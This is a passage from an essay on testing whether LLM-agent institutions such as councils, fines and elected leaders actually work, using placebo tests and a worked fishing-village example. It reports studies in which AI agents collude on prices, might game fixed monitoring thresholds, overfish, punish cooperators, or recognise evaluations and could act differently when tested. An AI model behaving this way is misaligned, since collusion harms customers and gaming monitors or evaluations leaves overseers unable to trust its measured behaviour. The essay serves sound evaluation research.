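If the written ban counts as the placebo, the function effect is 1.82 − 3.02, or −1.20 points. Lower scores mean less collusion, so a negative effect is an improvement. The ban alone lowered the score by only 0.08, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it.

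Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterring a firm that cares only about profit:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the penalty costs $400, the chance of a penalty must be at least 25 percent. With a ban that nobody enforces, *p* is zero, so the condition fails for any profit above zero.

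The written ban was an incomplete placebo because firms in the enforced market also received a notice every round about their standing and possible penalties, and these notices might have changed their behaviour even without fines. A stricter placebo would send the same notices and record the same fines without collecting them. The early rounds would be the most informative, since the firms might soon notice that the fines cost them nothing.

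The number of runs also makes the evidence look more general than it is, because the 90 runs per condition came from only six combinations of models. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six. If enforcement made no difference, all six would move in the same direction by chance about 3 percent of the time. This is good evidence of an effect in this market, but much weaker than 90 independent tests would be.

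### When deliberation helps by itself

Words had little effect in that market because each firm could profit by ignoring them. They may have more effect where agents want the same result but lack a plan. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an earlier version of the shared fishery. Candidates wrote plans for managing the fish, the other agents elected one candidate, and the winner's plan appeared in every agent's instructions. Each agent still chose its own catch in private.

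Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare scores by 55.4 percent and their survival time by 128.6 percent, even though no vote was binding. Several things could explain this. Agents may all be willing to take a safe share but not know how much that is, and a common plan gives them a number. The leader also saw each agent's actual catch and reported on it before the discussion, so an agent that took too much risked exposure. In some runs the leader was free to lie, but an inaccurate report could still remind agents that the stock was limited.

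The benefit might not depend on the election itself. To test this, an experimenter could hold the same vote, ignore the result and appoint a candidate at random, without telling the agents. If the fish lasted just as long, the groups needed a plan and a report but not an election. Faulkner and colleagues compared elected leaders with fixed ones and found that elected leaders did best. But voters usually chose leaders whose personas favoured the group, so the election may have worked mainly by selecting better leaders. Appointing a leader at random would remove that advantage, so the election's measured function effect would include it.

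### Three councils with the same paperwork

In this invented example, three fishing villages, A, B and C, each have twelve agents, a lake that holds up to 100 fish, and a council. An inspector checks each council for ten features, such as a charter, an elected chair, regular minutes and a published catch limit, and finds nine of the ten in each.

The experimenter then runs each village 30 times under three conditions. In the binding condition, software stops agents from exceeding the council's limit. In the placebo condition, the council meets and votes as before, but the software lets agents take as many fish as they like. In the removed condition, there is no council and agents cannot discuss the lake. The outcome is the number of fish left after 20 rounds.

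| Condition | Form score | Fish left in A | Fish left in B | Fish left in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 9 out of 10 | 62 | 51 | 31 |
| Placebo | 9 out of 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Removed | 0 out of 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The function effect is 12 fish in village A and 1 fish in each of the others. The effect of deliberation, the placebo result minus the removed result, is 20 fish in A and B and none in C.

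A removal test alone would show that village B's council saves 21 fish, and someone might conclude that the votes are the reason. The placebo shows that almost all the benefit comes from talking. But someone who learned only that B's function effect was close to zero might abolish the council, and the lake would lose about 20 fish. In village C, neither the votes nor the meetings do any good.

Results also vary from run to run. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 fish in every condition, which means that individual runs typically differ from the average by about that much. The standard error of a difference between two averages of 30 runs is then

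√(20² ÷ 30 + 20² ÷ 30) ≈ 5.2

A rough 95 percent range extends two standard errors either way, or about 10 fish. The function effect is therefore probably between 2 and 22 fish in village A, and between −9 and 11 in B and C. A benefit of more than 11 fish in B and C is unlikely, but the experiment hasn't shown that their votes do nothing. If the villagers would care about a benefit of 5 fish, the experimenter needs a range of about 5 either way, which takes 128 runs per condition.

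Fewer runs can easily mislead. With ten per condition, the range for village A would stretch from about −6 to 30. With one run per condition, the binding council would leave fewer fish than its placebo about a third of the time, assuming results follow a bell curve. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* cites reviews which found that nearly all studies report only one run, so it reports 30 runs of its own simulated forum.

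Repeating a test with the same set-up cannot show whether the result depends on the wording of a prompt. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) propose in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that even exploratory findings should hold across random starting points, rephrased prompts and different models. A council that saves fish only when its agents run on one particular model may still be useful to someone who uses that model, but the result is weak evidence about agent councils in general.

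### Raising the load

Rehm's three lakes work as a load test because scarcity increased from one to the next. The benefit of lawmaking largely disappeared as it did. An institution that helps with a light task but fails with a heavy one is weak rather than hollow, since a hollow institution would make no difference at any load.

The load can also be too light. If a lake has so many fish that twelve agents cannot deplete it, even the best council will have no effect. The most informative load is one at which groups without the institution fail about half the time, which leaves room for the institution to improve or worsen the outcome. Rehm's abundant lake came close to this level.

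Scarcity is only one kind of load. An experimenter could also raise the volume of work, by giving a council one dispute a round, then five, then twenty, or increase conflict, by raising the number of agents that would profit from breaking the rules. At each level, the experimenter would run the groups with a binding council and with a placebo one, and plot the function effect against the load.

For the market with fines, the deterrence condition predicts that enforcement should fail when the profit from collusion exceeds *p* × *S*. Most of the fines in that experiment were a percentage of profits, so they would rise as collusion became more profitable, and a fixed fine would give a clearer test. If firms resumed colluding at about the predicted point, that would be strong evidence that the fines, rather than the notices, had restrained them.

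### Changing the names

Relabelling keeps the rules and payoffs of a situation but removes the familiar human words. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) relabelled one part of an institution, the penalty. Four agents contributed to a common pot for ten rounds and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. The study called the same penalty a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". Cooperation fell when the penalty was available, which the paper attributes to the penalty's cost rather than the connotations of its name.

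The same experiment revealed a more serious failure. With models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more to the pot were punished more. The option to punish looked like the one in human experiments, but it penalised the behaviour it was meant to encourage. The tendency was weaker in the larger models, and all three are small by current standards, so more capable models may choose their targets better.

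An experimenter could rename more than one word in the fishing village, calling the lake a "pool", the council "process K" and a vote "entering 1 or 0", and then measure the function effect under both sets of names. If village A's 12 fish fell to zero with the neutral names, its agents had relied on what they already knew about councils. The rules would then save fish only while the familiar names stayed in place.

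An unchanged effect would be harder to interpret, because the agents might recognise a council under any name. Barrie and Törnberg object to the naming game on the grounds that models may recognise it. They doubt that strange symbols would hide a game's structure and suggest inventing a new game. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt without using what it remembers, but they admit that this is difficult to test conclusively.

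### Changing the environment

An experiment could also address the dispute by making the remembered solution wrong. Suppose that after round 10 each fishing agent can make copies of itself, and every copy can vote. The experimenter would record how many rounds the agents take to change the voting rule and whether the fish survive. A council with the form of a working institution but not the function would keep holding orderly elections while one agent's copies outvoted everyone else. Some villages should continue without copying as controls, because agents might change the rule anyway.

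*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) ran a version of this test on individual restraint, but gave the agents no institution to revise. Agents drew on a shared resource. In one condition, each agent also had a reserve of 50 units, used 20 units a period to keep operating, and left the simulation for good when its reserve ran out. Lasting eight periods required 160 units, so an agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units a period to supply the 110 units its initial reserve didn't cover.

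When others took little, agents running on two of the models, Llama and Nova, shifted from taking what the group could sustain towards taking what they needed to stay solvent. The agents that went bankrupt were the most restrained. Restraint therefore protected the resource in one environment but removed agents from the other. Bankrupt agents could not take part in later measurements, so an experimenter who studied only the survivors would think the population had been greedier than it was.

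Other evidence suggests that agents may be slow to drop a procedure that no longer helps. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer had to learn a hidden norm to gain access to a community's shared reasoning. Agents copied unnecessary behaviour and continued even when it was explicitly penalised. Children copy useless actions too, but the paper argues that they do so because they take the actions for norms, and that they copy less when it puts them at a disadvantage. If the agents' habit extends to institutions, a council might keep its weekly meeting long after the meetings had begun to reduce its catch of fish.

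### Measuring the wrong function

A function effect of zero applies only to the outcome the experimenter chose to measure. Village C's council saves no fish, but it might divide the catch more equally or prevent quarrels. As with the rituals on Tanna, the experimenter needs a separate measure for each possible purpose.

The reverse mistake is to choose an outcome that the institution directly controls. In the simulated market, the monitoring program checked whether firms dominated or specialised in one good, and the collusion score relied on the same two signs. Firms might learn to keep both below the threshold and limit competition in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds are open to this kind of gaming. The firms' total profit fell by 16 percent under enforcement, which could mean that customers paid less, but some of the fall came from the fines.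 The prices customers paid would be a better independent check.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents might follow a council's limit because they realise they are in an experiment about cooperation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audited 576 simulation studies and showed their instructions to six frontier models. The models identified what the study was about in 65.2 percent of cases. Studies of public goods and shared resources, which include most simulated fisheries, were especially easy to identify, and only 10.5 percent hid their purpose from more than half the models.

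When agents recognize an experiment, its results can change. One experiment that the audit repeated had found that agents form friendships as a well-known theory predicts, for instance by treating a friend's enemy as an enemy. In the original version, 60.7 percent of the groups of three fitted the theory, but only 34.4 percent did when agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom. Another of the five repeated experiments, on how social networks grow, gave much the same pattern after the redesign, so an experiment that agents can recognize does not always produce a false result.

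Models may also notice evaluations in general. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly identify the evaluation prompt more than 70 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This internal difference makes it possible for a model to behave differently during evaluations, but does not prove that it does.

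In a placebo test, this problem would tend to make a working institution look ineffective, because agents that suspected a test would obey the limit even when nothing enforced it. If this raised village A's placebo result from 50 fish to 60, the function effect would shrink from 12 to 2. The council might still be essential in ordinary use, when the agents did not suspect a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring how easily models recognise a given evaluation. Designers could use it to compare several versions of a fishery test and choose the one models are least likely to recognise. They could also place the test inside work that agents already do, such as sharing a limited computing budget, and check the results against records from normal use.

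Prompts can distort a test even if agents suspect nothing. The PIMMUR audit asked the same six models to look for unnecessary steering in the studies' instructions, and on average they flagged about half. Their judgements agreed only moderately with those of human experts, so the true share is uncertain. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that designers steer agents this way because natural conversations wander. Designers have to tell agents what to discuss and when to decide, and the simulation gradually moves from modelling decisions to staging them. A prompt that tells villagers to respect their council would ruin the placebo test, because the test would then measure obedience to the prompt.

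### Institutions for rare crises

Some institutions matter only in rare emergencies. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) presents a shared knowledge base with increasingly severe sanctions for agents that misbehave. In simulations of 500 rounds, no agent ever triggered a sanction, partly because a reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad contributors. A removal test would have found that the sanctions had no effect, but according to the paper, they might still matter if a trusted agent turned malicious.

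Waiting for a crisis to arise on its own can take many runs. If one arises in 2 percent of runs, 30 runs have a 55 percent chance of containing none, and an experimenter would need about 150 runs to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one. Causing the crisis is usually better, for example by instructing one respected agent to start cheating in round 10. The function effect from such runs applies only to crises, so a designer also has to judge how often they will occur.

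Sanctions can also deter misbehavior without anyone using them. To test for this, an experimenter could leave the sanctions out of both sets of runs but announce them in one. If agents in that set misbehaved less, the announcement had deterred them, although the effect might fade once an agent discovered that misbehavior wasn't punished.

### Human-like form and human overseers

A council may be useful to the people who supervise agents even if it does nothing for the agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote their market's rules in a form that people can read, and their software kept a permanent log linking each penalty to a rule and the supporting evidence. The fines would work just as well if only machines could read the rules, but people can read them so that an auditor can check whether a penalty was justified.

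This is a real function, but it needs its own outcome measure. Experimenters could hide the same fault in the records of a familiar council and of an unfamiliar arrangement, then measure how often auditors find it and how long they take, instead of relying on how confident the auditors feel. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "fluency fallacy" for the danger of treating fluent, plausible agents as a valid model of human behaviour. Well-written minutes could give auditors similar false assurance about a council.

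### What the tests can say about copying

These experiments measure an institution's effects but not its origin, so failing a test does not prove that the agents copied anything. Agents could invent a voting system that no human has ever used, and it might still do nothing. A copied council could also fail for a technical reason, such as the missing connection between the votes and the store in the grain village.

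Passing these tests does not prove that the agents invented the institution either. A catch limit can protect a lake even if the agents took the idea from a fisheries textbook, just as Japan's army won battles with a structure borrowed from Europe. The changed-environment test comes closest to testing for invention, but an agent that revises a voting rule may be copying a reform that people once made.

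To show that village C's council was a case of isomorphic mimicry, an experimenter would need evidence that it had a human template, that its function effect was close to zero in a precise enough experiment, and that its form had convinced an audience. To test the last of these, the experimenter could give overseers the minutes of village A's council and of village C's, and ask how well each one governs its lake. If the overseers trusted both councils equally, they would be crediting C's council with saving fish when it had not.
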